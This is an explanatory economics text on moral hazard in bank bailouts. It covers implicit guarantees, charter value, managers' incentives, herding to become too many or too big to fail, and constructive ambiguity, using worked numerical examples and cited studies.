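A guarantor could remove the temptation by charging 10 to cover the bold strategy and nothing to cover the cautious one. A flat fee would leave the temptation in place. If the guarantor charged 3 whatever the firm did, the shareholders would expect 2 from caution and 12 from boldness, still a difference of 10. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, concludes that fixed-rate deposit insurance encourages excessive risk and cannot last without regulation. An implicit guarantee is a more extreme case because the firm pays no fee.

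### Lenders who stop charging for risk

Limited liability alone does not make the bold strategy profitable, because lenders without a guarantee will ask for more interest. If they see the firm choosing a swing of 25, they know they will get back only 75 half the time, so they must receive 115 the other half to recover their 95 on average. The shareholders then get 10 or nothing, an average of 5, which is the same as they would get from caution. If the bold strategy destroyed any wealth, the shareholders would bear the whole loss and so have a reason to reject it.

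A guarantee removes the extra charge, because lenders who expect a rescue will accept 95 whatever the firm does. In a good year the shareholders then keep 30 instead of 10, and in a bad year they get nothing with or without the guarantee. Wiping out the shareholders therefore does not remove their gain, which comes entirely in good years. The rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's large depositors in 2023 could encourage risk in this way, even though its shareholders were not protected.

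Lenders seem to charge banks more when they think a rescue is less likely. American banks' credit spreads rose by 34 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after 2010, and Falasconi (2026) attributes 28 of those basis points to lower perceived odds of a bailout.

But lenders can discourage risk only if the rate they charge depends on what the firm does. Suppose they must set the rate first, and the firm then chooses its strategy in secret. If the lenders expect caution and ask to be repaid 95, the shareholders choose boldness because they can expect 15 instead of 5. If the lenders expect boldness and ask for 115, the shareholders still choose boldness, because caution would leave them with nothing even in a good year. The lenders have then guessed correctly and set a fair rate, but it doesn't restrain the firm. In this case, a guarantee makes the shareholders richer without changing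 their strategy.

### When the owners turn reckless

In the base example, the firm has a 2 percent chance of failing in any year if it is careful and a 10 percent chance if it is reckless. Suppose that in a year when it survives, its owners earn 10 billion dollars if they were careful and 12 billion if they were reckless. If it fails and nobody rescues it, they lose 20 billion. A bailout spares them this loss but brings them no profit. Let *b* be the chance of a bailout, as the owners see it, if the firm fails. Their expected earnings, in billions, are

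$$\text{careful: } 0.98\times 10-0.02\times 20\,(1-b)=9.8-0.4\,(1-b)$$

$$\text{reckless: } 0.90\times 12-0.10\times 20\,(1-b)=10.8-2\,(1-b)$$

If the owners are sure that nobody will rescue the firm, they earn 9.4 by being careful and 8.8 by being reckless, so they are careful. If they are sure of a bailout, they earn 9.8 by being careful and 10.8 by being reckless, so they are reckless. If *b* is the chance they give to a bailout, the two choices earn the same when 1.6(1 − *b*) = 1, or *b* = 0.375. Above 37.5 percent, the owners choose to be reckless, with the costs to society set out earlier. To keep them careful, a government only has to convince them that a rescue is fairly unlikely, not that it is impossible.

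The threshold depends on how much the owners have at stake. If an unrescued failure costs them *L* instead of 20, it becomes

$$b^{*}=1-\frac{12.5}{L}$$

The 12.5 billion is the average extra profit from recklessness, 1 billion, divided by the added chance of failure, 8 percentage points. Owners who stand to lose 40 billion stay careful until the chance of a bailout reaches about 69 percent. Those who stand to lose less than 12.5 billion are reckless even if they expect no bailout.

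These figures assume that the bailout protects the owners. Now suppose that the authorities always wipe out the owners but may rescue the lenders, who would otherwise lose 20 billion if the firm failed. Suppose also that lenders can see how the firm behaves and charge it fairly for its risk, and that the profits of 10 and 12 are calculated after this charge. The charge averages 0.4 a year for a careful firm (2 percent of 20) and 2 for a reckless one. If lenders are sure of a rescue, they drop the charge, which saves the reckless firm 1.6 more than the careful one. If they think a rescue has a 37.5 percent chance, the reckless firm saves 0.6 more, which exactly closes the gap between 9.4 and 8.8.

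So the owners turn reckless at the same 37.5 percent, even though every failure ruins them. This is because the lenders have as much at stake as the owners and pass on the full value of their protection by charging lower interest. If a bailout would save both groups, the owners turn reckless at 18.75 percent. Making owners bear their own losses helps but does not remove the moral hazard from protecting lenders.

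### A future worth guarding

Much of what owners lose when a firm fails may be its charter value, or franchise value. This is the present value of the profits expected if the firm stays in business, after covering all its costs, including the cost of capital. The name comes from the charter that permits a bank to operate. In the formula above, a larger charter value means a larger *L*.

Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, illustrate the effect with an imaginary FirstRisk Bank, which has little capital and no valuable future business. Its owners lend to a risky technology start-up because they will earn a great deal if it repays and lose almost nothing if it does not. The start-up happens to become the leader of its industry, and the bank can now expect years of profit from lending to it. To protect those profits, the owners make safer loans and build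 up the bank's capital. They have more reason to be careful when another bank could not easily take over the lending relationship, because they could not then sell it if their own bank got into trouble.

Charter value can come from a bank's efficiency, its branches, its knowledge of its borrowers, or laws that limit competition. For much of the twentieth century, American banks could not operate across state lines, many states restricted new branches, and a federal rule capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition reduced the value of banks' charters, and that banks responded by holding riskier assets and less capital. This would explain why deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years and ran into trouble in the early 1980s. The insurance had always rewarded risk, but the prospect of losing a valuable charter had previously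 deterred banks from taking it.

The thrifts, American institutions that specialised in mortgages, lost charter value as new competitors such as money market funds cut into their future profits. They also lost capital when interest rates rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, because their old low-rate mortgages fell in value. As Demsetz and colleagues describe, the owners then had little reason to put in fresh capital. Many of them used insured deposits to buy high-risk bonds and commercial property. Taxpayers had to rescue the fund that insured the thrifts' deposits because so many thrifts failed. Shareholders in the put-option example would behave as these owners did if the assets had fallen to 92 against debts of 95.

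Charter value, the value of a bank's future business, does not appear on its balance sheet, so a bank may have more to lose than its accounts show. The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024) makes this point about the American banks that lost money on long-term assets when interest rates rose before the bank failures of 2023. Their charter value could offset some of those losses and might discourage them from gambling.

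A profitable future can also make it easier to take risks. In *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* (2019), Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu point out that lenders will lend more to a profitable bank, which can then take risks on a larger scale. They find that this effect is stronger when limits on borrowing are loose. Suppose that, in the base example, a valuable future doubled the owners' potential loss to 40 billion but also let the firm borrow enough to raise its reckless profit from 12 billion to 15 billion. Recklessness would then bring in 3.7 billion more on average before counting failures, while the extra chance of failure would cost 3.2 billion, so the owners would choose to be reckless even without a bailout.

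Charter value also restrains the owners only if they would lose it when the firm fails. It gives them no reason to be careful if they are sure of a rescue that lets them keep the firm, but they still have that reason if the authorities would save the firm and take it away from them.

### Bailouts that encourage care

A bank is more careful when it has a valuable future to lose, so a bailout policy that makes its future more valuable might reduce risk. Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999), in *Bank Bailouts*, call this the value effect. They find that it outweighs the moral hazard when a central bank commits in advance to rescuing banks only in certain circumstances, such as after a bad shock to the whole economy.

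In the base example, suppose that the owners' only loss from a failure is the firm's future, which is worth 15 billion to them if the firm survives. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that a general crisis will destroy the firm, however carefully they run it. The future is then worth only 12 billion to them today. This is less than the 12.5 billion needed to make them careful, so they are reckless even though they expect no bailout. If the government promises to rescue only firms that a general crisis brings down, the future is worth 15 billion again and the owners become careful.

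The policy works only if the government can tell bad luck from bad management. With 15 at stake, the owners become reckless again if they think the chance of being rescued from a failure they caused is above 16.7 percent. The policy would therefore fail if officials mistakenly rescued one careless firm in five.

Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, study a similar effect when the danger comes from other banks. In their model there are two banks, and each chooses how carefully to monitor its loans. If one fails, it may bring down the other, however good the other's loans are. This makes monitoring less worthwhile, and each bank's carelessness gives the other still less reason to be careful. When neither can expect a bailout, both choose loans that would succeed with probability

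$$q=\frac{(1-\alpha)X}{c-\alpha X}$$

where α is the chance that one bank's failure brings down the other, *X* is what success is worth to the owners, and *c* measures how costly monitoring is. With *X* = 9 and *c* = 10, a bank with nothing to fear from the other would choose a success rate of 90 percent. If α is 0.5, the rate falls to about 82 percent.

Suppose the government always rescues a failing bank, which stops the damage from spreading, but lets the owners keep a share δ of what success would have brought them. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski call this share the bailout rent. Each bank then chooses a success rate of (1 − δ)*X*/*c*. With these numbers, bailouts make both banks more careful only if the owners keep less than about 9 percent. If α is 0.2 instead, the limit is about 2.4 percent. Bailouts can therefore reduce risk when failures spread easily and the owners keep almost nothing,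 but a fairly small share for the owners is enough to reverse the result.

A guarantee can make a bank more careful even about risks it controls, if its lenders could not have responded to those risks anyway. This is the main result of *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* (Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2016). Lenders who cannot see a bank's choices charge for the risk they expect. The bank pays that rate however carefully it behaves, which leaves it with less profit to protect. A guarantee lowers the rate, so the bank gains more from success and takes more care.

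In their illustrative numerical example, a bank without a guarantee chooses a 70 percent chance of success if all its lenders can see its risks, and about 54 percent if none can. With a full guarantee, it chooses 61.5 percent in either case. The guarantee therefore makes the bank riskier if more than 38.5 percent of its debt responds to its choices, and safer if less does (the similar 37.5 percent figure in the base example is unrelated). The possibility that a guarantee makes a bank safer is worth taking seriously, because Bliss and Flannery found little sign that investors influence bank managers' day-to-day decisions.

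The effect depends on whether regulation limits the bank's borrowing. If a bank may choose its own capital, a guarantee leads it to borrow more, because it no longer needs to reassure lenders by putting its owners' money at risk. Cordella and colleagues find that this extra borrowing outweighs the benefit of cheaper debt, so the guarantee always increases risk, although they rely on simulations for part of this result. A capital requirement that prevents the extra borrowing preserves the benefit. By this reasoning, expected bailouts do more harm in firms that face no such requirement. The guarantee also gives a bank less reason to be open about its risks, since lenders no longer reward openness with lower rates.

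Protecting the owners or managers themselves, by contrast, always increases risk in this model, because it insures them against something they fully control. Cordella and his co-authors therefore argue that a rescue should wipe out the shareholders and replace the top managers and the board.

Most of these results depend on the government keeping its promises. A policy of rescuing only unlucky firms includes a promise to let careless ones fail. In the base example, the government has no more reason to keep that promise than any other, because a rescue costs less than a failure whoever is to blame. Levy Yeyati and Cordella assume that the central bank can commit itself. If it cannot, firms will also expect help after their own mistakes, and the moral hazard may return. The benefit from cheaper debt depends less on commitment because the government does not have to refuse any firm a rescue,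 but it must still be willing to wipe out the owners when it saves the lenders.

### When managers decide

Owners of large firms usually leave decisions to managers, who may want less risk than the owners do. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, while a manager depends on one job and has skills and a reputation that may be worth less elsewhere. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, argue that managers' caution can offset some of the moral hazard that guarantees create. The guarantor may therefore benefit when managers neglect shareholders' interests.

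Suppose the manager of the firm in the base example receives a bonus of $500,000 for each billion dollars of profit and would lose $16 million if dismissed. Without a guarantee, recklessness would raise her expected bonus by $500,000, but the added risk of dismissal would cost her an expected $1.28 million, so she is careful. Now suppose a bailout would save the lenders, who stand to lose $20 billion and charge for risk as before. If it would also save her job, she becomes reckless once the probability of a bailout exceeds 37.5 percent. If the rescuers would dismiss her, she stays careful until that probability reaches 97.5 percent.

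Dismissal is a strong deterrent here, but the owners can weaken it. If they double her bonus to a million for each billion of profit, she turns reckless at 17.5 percent even though she knows she will lose her job in any failure. The owners have good reason to do this when lenders expect a rescue, because the firm then keeps more of the profit from a successful gamble.

The behaviour of American banks in the 1990s is consistent with this. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan studied 367 bank holding companies (firms that own banks) from 1991 to 1995. Where charter value was high, managers' share ownership made no difference to risk, presumably because owners and managers both had a lot to lose. Among banks with low charter value, those whose managers owned no shares took less risk. These banks made up only about 4 percent of the sample, and most of them gave their managers shares within a year,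 after which they tended to take more risk. Managers' caution may therefore protect the guarantor for only a short time. Some banks may also have had high charter values because they had already settled the conflict between owners and managers, in which case charter value would not have brought the two sides together.

Powerful shareholders may be able to get a riskier strategy without changing the manager's pay. Hughes, Mester and Moon describe a 2009 study of the largest banks in several countries, in which Laeven and Levine found that large shareholders with diversified investments generally preferred riskier strategies than managers did and had enough power to get them.

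Managers are not always more cautious than shareholders. Gorton and Rosen argued in 1995 that bad managers in a declining industry may take large risks to hide their poor prospects from shareholders, who would prefer safer assets. In that case, the threat of dismissal might make a manager take more risk to keep her job.

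## How firms make a bailout likelier by growing or failing together

In the base example, the owners become reckless once they think the chance of a bailout is above 37.5 percent. So far they have taken that chance as given, but firms can often raise it. A firm can grow until the government cannot accept its failure, or it can take the same risks as its rivals so that they all fail at once. Economists call the second strategy collective moral hazard, and it works because governments are more likely to rescue many failing firms than one.

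### Too many to fail

When one bank fails, a sound rival can usually buy it. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, argue that a government should prefer such a sale, because the rival knows how to run a bank and the price it pays helps to cover the insured deposits. When many banks fail together, the few survivors cannot afford to buy them all, and outside buyers would earn less from the same loans. If that loss of earnings is large enough, a bailout costs less than a sale, and the government rescues the banks.

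Changing one number in the base example gives the same result. Suppose there are two firms, and that a failure costs society only 20 billion dollars if the other firm survives and can buy the failed one. If both fail, each failure costs 100, as before. Costs per firm, in billions of dollars, are then

| | One firm fails | Both firms fail |
|---|---|---|
| Government lets it fail | 20 | 100 |
| Government rescues it | 40 | 40 |

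The government rescues the two firms only if both fail. If both are careful and their risks are unrelated, each fails in 2 percent of years. A failing firm then has only a 2 percent chance of a bailout, because the other firm must fail too, so its owners stay careful. If the firms take the same risks, they fail together and the government always rescues them. Owners who copied each other would earn 9.8 billion a year instead of 9.4 billion if they stayed careful, and 10.8 billion if both turned reckless. The expected cost to society of each firm would rise from about 0.4 billion a year to 0.8 billion if they copied each other but stayed careful, and to 4 billion if they turned reckless.

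If the firms believed the government's promise to let both of them fail, they would keep their risks separate. But once both have failed, the government again saves 60 per firm by breaking that promise.

In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, two banks each choose one of two industries to lend to. Let *s* be the chance that an industry repays its loans, *G* the value of a bailout to a bank's owners if both banks fail, and *D* the profit that a lone survivor makes by buying its rival cheaply. Lending to the same industry raises the chance of a joint failure from (1 − *s*)² to 1 − *s*, an increase of *s*(1 − *s*). It also removes a bank's chance of being the only survivor, which was *s*(1 − *s*) as well. The owners' gain from choosing the same industry is therefore

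$$s(1-s)(G-D)$$

Banks take the same risks when a bailout is worth more to them than the chance of buying a failed rival cheaply. In the base example, a bailout spares the owners a loss of 20 billion, so they would choose different risks only if a lone survivor could expect to make more than 20 billion by buying its rival.

The incentives change when one bank is much bigger than the other. Only the big bank can afford to buy the other, so only it gains from surviving alone. If the big bank fails, the government will rescue it whatever happens to the small one, because no other bank can buy it. The small bank gets a bailout only if the big one fails too. The small bank therefore wants to copy the big bank, while the big bank prefers to differ from the small one.

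Some American lending fits this pattern. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a 1987 study by Jain and Gupta, who found that regional banks followed 24 large banks into lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982 to 1984. But the regional banks may have followed because they assumed that the large ones knew more about these countries. Managers also have a reason to copy each other even if they expect no rescue, because a loss does less harm to their reputations when everyone else has the same loss. Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledge that they had no direct evidence linking herding to the way governments treat joint failures.

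There is better evidence that governments treat joint failures more gently. Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail*, studied bank failures in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. Governments were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak, even after allowing for the bank's size and the state of the economy.

### When everyone else is gambling

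Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, attribute herding to the kind of help banks receive rather than to a shortage of buyers. In their model, no bank can run another's projects better than an outsider. A central bank that lowers interest rates cannot restrict the benefit to banks in trouble. Cheap credit also reaches people with wasteful projects, and this damage is much the same whether two banks need help or twenty. Lowering rates is therefore worthwhile only if many banks are in trouble.

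Banks in the model decide how much cash to keep for a crisis. Suppose that in a crisis, a project needs another 100 for every 100 already invested. At normal interest rates, a bank can borrow 60 against the project's future income, so it needs 40 in reserve. If the central bank cuts rates far enough for the same income to support a loan of 75, the bank needs only 25. If the cut is deep enough, it needs no reserve. Holding cash leaves less to invest at the start, so banks that expect low rates in a crisis hold less cash and grow larger.

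The same central bank can then face either of two outcomes. If banks expect no help, they keep 40 in reserve and get through the crisis at normal rates, so the central bank has no reason to cut rates. If they expect a deep cut, they keep nothing, and only a deep cut can save them. The central bank makes the cut if the banks' investments are large enough to justify the damage it does. The banks' expectations come true either way. Banks are better off in the outcome where they keep no reserves, but society is worse off.

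To see how one firm's choice affects the next, suppose the base example has ten firms, all exposed to the same shocks. Careful firms fail in the worst 2 percent of years and reckless ones in the worst 10 percent. Each failure again costs 100, whether or not other firms fail. A rescue costs 40 per firm plus a fixed 270 for the side effects of low interest rates. The government refuses to rescue four firms, because that would cost 430 and letting them fail would cost 400. It agrees to rescue five, because the rescue would cost 470 and the failures 500.

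A careful firm fails only when all ten do, so it can count on a rescue, and its owners earn 9.8. If fewer than four of the other firms are reckless, a reckless firm will fail without help in 8 percent of years, and its owners will earn 9.2. If four or more of the others are reckless, a reckless firm can always count on a rescue, and its owners will earn 10.8. A firm therefore gains from being reckless only if at least four others are reckless too.

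In the summer of 2007 Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, said that as long as the music was playing, "you have to get up and dance". Farhi and Tirole quote this as an example of their argument. But a banker trying to match his rivals' profits might have said the same without thinking about a rescue.

When banks in the model can choose the circumstances in which they are likely to fail, they all choose the same ones. In standard financial theory, by contrast, a firm can raise money more cheaply if its profits hold up when everyone else's fall. Banks may even keep less cash when they expect a worse crisis, since the central bank will then have more reason to step in.

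Direct payments to troubled banks would avoid the side effects of low interest rates, but officials may not know which banks are in trouble, and some of the money would go to banks that do not need it. Farhi and Tirole find that the best rescue always includes low rates, and adds direct payments only when the crisis affects a large share of banks. Banks therefore still have a reason to take the same risks as each other, even when the government can pay them directly.

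### Requiring banks to hold cash

Farhi and Tirole's remedy is a liquidity requirement, which makes every bank keep enough cash to get through a crisis at normal interest rates. In the example above, that is 40 for every 100 invested. A limit on short-term debt would have the same effect. The central bank then gains nothing by cutting rates, so the reckless outcome is no longer possible. Chari and Kehoe's limits on debt also remove the temptation to rescue, but they don't work as well as a believable promise. The liquidity requirement does, because it makes banks hold only what they would have held if they had expected no help.

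A liquidity requirement is harder to enforce in practice. In an earlier version of the paper, *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch and Systemic Bailouts* (2009), Farhi and Tirole consider banks that meet the requirement with cheap assets that may turn out to be worthless in a crisis. The more banks do this, the more likely the central bank is to help when the assets fail, which encourages others to buy them too. Regulators therefore have to check the quality of a bank's reserves as well as the amount. In the model, paying banks to hold liquid assets would make matters worse, because they would use the saving to expand, and a crisis would then threaten more investment. If supervision is expensive, Farhi and Tirole would start with the banks the authorities are most tempted to save.

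Breaking up large banks does not help in their model, since ten small banks without reserves put as much investment at risk as one large one. It would help if a large bank's failure did more damage than the failure of several small banks of the same total size. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, a break-up might even encourage herding, because small banks have more to gain from it.

### Paying to become too big to fail

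A firm is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that the government would rescue it. Growth brings this protection only if the damage from a failure rises faster than the cost of a rescue. Suppose each of two firms would cost society 30 if it failed and 40 to rescue, so the government would let either fail. If they merge, the combined firm may be too large for anyone to buy, and its failure might cost 100. A rescue would cost 80, so the government would rescue it.

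In the base example, the certainty of a rescue is worth 1.4 billion a year to the owners. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that has a present value of 14 billion, so they could afford to pay a lot for a merger that made a rescue certain.

American banks seem to have paid for this kind of protection. Brewer and Jagtiani (2011), in *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*, examined 406 mergers between publicly traded banks from 1991 to 2004. They measured the premium in each merger as the amount by which the offer exceeded the target's market value five trading days before the announcement. They compared the mergers that took a bank past $100 billion in assets with the rest, allowing for differences in risk, growth, location and relative size. The buyers in the eight mergers that crossed that line paid at least $15.3 billion extra, which was at least half of the total premium in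 those deals.

Investors' reactions support this interpretation. The combined market value of buyer and target rose more in these mergers than in others, which suggests that the buyers were not simply overpaying. Banks that crossed the threshold could also borrow more cheaply, whereas banks already above it did not reduce their borrowing costs by buying smaller ones.

Still, eight mergers are not many, and Brewer and Jagtiani chose the $100 billion threshold after trying several, since no law set one. When they measured the premium as a percentage of the target's value, the difference was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. Size may also bring market power and political influence, which are worth paying for even if no rescue ever comes. An earlier study by Benston, Hunter and Wall found little sign that banks merged in the 1980s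 to gain more from government guarantees. However, the $15.3 billion includes only what the buyers paid the targets' shareholders, and the buyers probably kept some of the benefit.

A bank just below the threshold may have the strongest reason to grow. In 1984 the US Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, implied that the government could not let the eleven largest banks fail. According to Brewer and Jagtiani, O'Hara and Shaw found that shares in the banks thought to be protected rose that day by an average of 1.3 percent more than market movements would explain, while shares in the banks just below the cutoff did worst.

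### Borrowing to redirect a rescue

Firms can also make a bailout more likely by lending to one another, so that one failure threatens the rest. When Russia tightened bank credit in 1992, firms ran up huge unpaid bills to each other. The government feared that bad firms would drag down good ones, and the central bank lent firms more. Acharya and Yorulmazer think it plausible that the firms were partly trying to bring on a rescue, although they also needed to replace the bank loans they had lost. AI companies that depend on one another might have a similar opportunity.

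A new loan can also change which firm the authorities rescue. Egressy and Wattenhofer (2021), in *Bailouts in Financial Networks*, give an example with three banks, here called A, B and C. A and B are insolvent, and A owes money to B. The central bank follows a known rule that weighs the value destroyed by bankruptcies against its own losses, giving its own losses more weight.

Saving B directly would cost 1 and leave its owners with nothing. Saving A would cost 2, but A could then repay B, whose owners would end up with 2. Under its rule, the central bank would save B. So before the rescue, B borrows 1 from C and promises to pay back 2. B is now 2 short instead of 1. Saving it would cost as much as saving A and still leave A bankrupt, so the central bank saves A instead. B's and C's owners each end up 1 better off, and the central bank is 1 worse off.

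The trick works only if the central bank has a fixed rule that the banks know, which is one argument for keeping such rules secret. A supervisor might also notice a loan at 100 percent interest just before a crisis. In a large network, the banks may be unable to work out which of them the central bank will save. Egressy and Wattenhofer prove that, for several reasonable aims, choosing the best banks to rescue is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is easier when only a few big banks matter.

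### What limits these strategies

A government can make joint failure less attractive by taking shares in the banks it rescues. Suppose a rescued bank's future is worth 10 billion and a lone survivor would make 3 billion by buying its rival. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, the government must then take at least 70 percent of a rescued bank to stop the banks from copying each other. But owners left with too small a share may run the bank for their own benefit. If they need at least 40 percent to run it properly, the government can take only 60 percent, and the banks still choose the same risks. The government could also subsidise survivors that buy failed rivals, which would make surviving alone more profitable.

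Dismissing managers may not be enough either. The manager in the earlier bonus example, who expected to lose her job in any failure, stayed careful until the chance of a bailout reached 97.5 percent. Firms that are sure to fail together can push that chance to 100 percent.

Competition discourages herding, because banks that crowd into one industry drive down the interest they can charge there. They can partly avoid this by sharing large loans among themselves, or by all making the same bet on interest rates.

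Size does not guarantee a rescue. In 2008 the American authorities arranged a rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns, which had about $395 billion in assets in late 2007, but let Lehman Brothers fail, although it had $691 billion.

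## Constructive ambiguity

Constructive ambiguity is deliberate vagueness about whether, when and on what terms an authority will rescue a failing firm. Its advocates hope that firms will take care because they cannot count on a bailout, while the authority stays free to act in an emergency. Some officials have tried to create this kind of doubt, which investment bankers also had about the American authorities after the rescue of Bear Stearns and the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

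### From diplomacy to central banking

Writers often credit the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to Henry Kissinger, US Secretary of State from 1973 to 1977, who reportedly used ambiguity to negotiate international agreements. Vague wording in a treaty lets each side interpret it differently, so both can sign.

E. Gerald Corrigan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used the term "constructive ambiguity" about banking before the Senate Banking Committee on 2 May 1990. According to Wrightson's *E. Gerald Corrigan*, a collection of his remarks, he wanted the authorities to be ambiguous about "what they will do, how they will do it, and when". He granted that people in financial markets dislike uncertainty, "but that is just the point". He also regretted that nobody would ever write a cookbook for dealing with troubled banks. Vinogradov (2006), in *Bank Insolvencies, Regulatory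 Forbearance and Ambiguity*, credits Corrigan with making the term popular, though it is less certain that he invented it.

Corrigan was less vague about large banks. A few months earlier he had written that the banking agencies were "reluctant to tolerate the sudden and uncontrolled failure of large institutions". In the same passage, quoted in the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, he added that the agencies generally preferred to shrink such a bank gradually, merge it or give it new capital. A banker who read both statements might have been unsure what would happen to his shareholders and his job, but he could be fairly confident that somebody would prevent a sudden collapse.

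### What the authority keeps vague

"Constructive ambiguity" can describe several different policies. One is random rescue, in which the authority saves some failing firms according to fixed odds. It could publish the odds, because a firm that knows them still does not know whether it will be saved.

Another policy is to have a rule but keep it secret. Firms then have to guess, and secrecy restrains them only if they underestimate their chances of a bailout. In the base example, the owners stay careful as long as they think the chance is below 37.5 percent. If they guessed 30 percent while the government meant to rescue the firm every time, the cost to society would be 0.8 billion dollars a year, the lowest figure in the original table.

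It would be hard to keep bank owners mistaken about their chances of rescue for long, because every rescue gives them evidence, as the protection of uninsured depositors did in March 2023. Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, points out that central bankers' usual defence of secrecy conflicts with the standard assumption of rational expectations. If banks can work out what the authority will do, the authority gains nothing by refusing to announce it. He cites a study by Goodhart and Schoenmaker of 104 failing banks worldwide, of which the authorities rescued 73 and liquidated 31. Owners who assumed they had the same 70 percent chance of rescue would take reckless risks, although saving a bank does not always mean sparing its owners.

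The authority can also leave little doubt that it will rescue a firm but not say on what terms. It may wipe out the shareholders or leave them a stake, and it may repay all the lenders or only some. This policy is easier to carry out than a refusal to rescue, because imposing a loss on shareholders does far less damage than letting the firm collapse. Suppose the government in the base example is sure to keep the firm going, but the owners see at least a 62.5 percent chance that they will lose their 20 billion. They stay careful, and the cost to society is again 0.8.

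Keeping a firm in doubt about a rescue works only if its lenders were not already charging it for its risks. If they were, the authority would have to keep the lenders in doubt too, because guaranteeing the lenders' rescue is enough to make the firm reckless. But lenders who are unsure of a rescue may rush to withdraw their money.

Vagueness about timing can turn into forbearance, which means letting a failing bank carry on in the hope that it will recover. Vinogradov gives the example of First City Bancorporation, an insolvent American bank that the FDIC kept open with public assistance from 1988. Its losses continued, and it closed in 1992.

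### Rescue by lottery

Random rescue is the easiest of these policies to analyse. Suppose the government in the base example could bind itself to hold a lottery whenever the firm failed, with a probability of rescue just under 37.5 percent. The owners would stay careful, so the firm would fail in 2 percent of years. Each failure would cost 40 billion with a rescue and 100 billion without one, an average of about 77.5 billion. The expected cost is therefore 2 percent of that, or about 1.55 billion a year.

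| Policy, if the firm believes it | The firm is | Expected cost per year, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Never rescue | careful | 2 |
| Rescue with a chance just under 37.5% | careful | 1.55 |
| Rescue with a chance just over 37.5% | reckless | 7.75 |
| Always rescue | reckless | 4 |

The lottery is better than a credible refusal because it keeps the firm just as careful and avoids some of the damage when the firm fails through bad luck. But the best chance of rescue is just below the worst one. If the government sets the chance slightly too high, the firm becomes reckless and the government still lets it collapse most of the time, which costs almost twice as much as rescuing it every time.

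A government that set the odds close to the threshold would therefore need to know the threshold precisely. If the chance that the firm would turn out to be reckless were above about 7 percent, the lottery would be worse than a credible refusal, and above about 40 percent it would also be worse than a certain rescue. A cautious government might choose odds of 25 percent, which would cost 1.7 a year and leave some room for error. If a bailout would also save lenders who charge for risk, the threshold would fall to 18.75 percent, and the lottery would cost at least about 1.78.

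The lottery has the same flaw as a promise never to rescue. If the firm fails and the draw goes against it, the government will ignore the draw, because a rescue costs 40 and letting the firm fail costs 100. The firm can foresee this, so it treats the published 37.5 percent chance of rescue as 100 percent. A government that has not bound itself would be willing to leave the decision to chance only if rescue and failure cost the same.

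Reputation might help the government keep to the lottery. If one broken promise led firms to expect a rescue every time, obeying a draw against rescue would cost 60 now and preserve a saving of 2.45 a year (4 minus 1.55). That saving is slightly more than the 2 a year that a reputation for never rescuing would save. But cheating on a lottery is harder to detect than breaking a promise never to rescue, because the government can always attribute a rescue to the draw. Even an honest lottery would produce three rescues in a row about 5 percent of the time. Holding the draw in public would solve this problem, but it is hard to imagine a finance minister letting a major bank collapse because of a random draw.

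### Models that assume the authority can bind itself

Freixas weighs the costs and benefits of rescuing a single bank, and the result depends on whether the lender of last resort can commit to a policy. If it cannot, it does whatever is cheaper once the bank has failed. Banks foresee this and choose their funding to gain as much as they can from the expected rescue. If it can commit, the best policy is either to rescue the bank every time or to rescue it with some probability. He considers rescuing with some probability a possible foundation for constructive ambiguity, which he also calls creative ambiguity.

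In his model, the decision also depends on how much uninsured debt the bank has. Rescuing a bank in effect extends deposit insurance to lenders who had none, which subsidises the bank's funding. The lender of last resort therefore considers only banks whose uninsured debt is low enough, and because rescues are costly it saves only some of those. The policy stays much the same if managers respond to it by taking more risk. But if monitoring by uninsured lenders does a lot to discipline a bank, the lender of last resort may instead consider only banks with enough uninsured debt. Presumably this gives banks a reason to keep lenders who will monitor them. An authority that wanted to use the rule would first have to know how well lenders monitor banks, and Bliss and Flannery's weak and mixed evidence suggests that this is hard to establish.

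Freixas concludes that the case for never rescuing a bank is very weak, because an authority that can commit itself always does better with a suitable lottery. The base example is consistent with this, since 1.55 is less than 2. But the comparison assumes that the authority can commit itself, and the problem arose because it could not.

Even a government that could commit perfectly would do better to always rescue some banks than to leave their rescue uncertain. In the base example, a government that decides by lottery must refuse a rescue 62.5 percent of the time to keep the firm careful. If an unassisted failure cost more than about 296 billion instead of 100 billion, these refusals would do so much damage that the government would prefer to rescue the firm every time and accept its recklessness. In Freixas's model, too, banks whose collapse would do enough harm are certain to be rescued.

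Eijffinger and Nijskens, in *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity*, also study an authority that can commit to rescuing a bank with some probability. They rule out a promise never to rescue as not credible, because keeping it would cost too much, while a certain rescue would cause moral hazard. Under their mixed policy, the bank holds more capital and liquid assets than the rules require, unless these are too expensive.

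A bank that disbelieves a promise never to rescue has no obvious reason to believe a promise to refuse some of the time. In the base example, each refusal costs the government an extra 60 billion under either policy. Partial refusal requires fewer refusals, but the government still has to decide on each one after a firm has failed.

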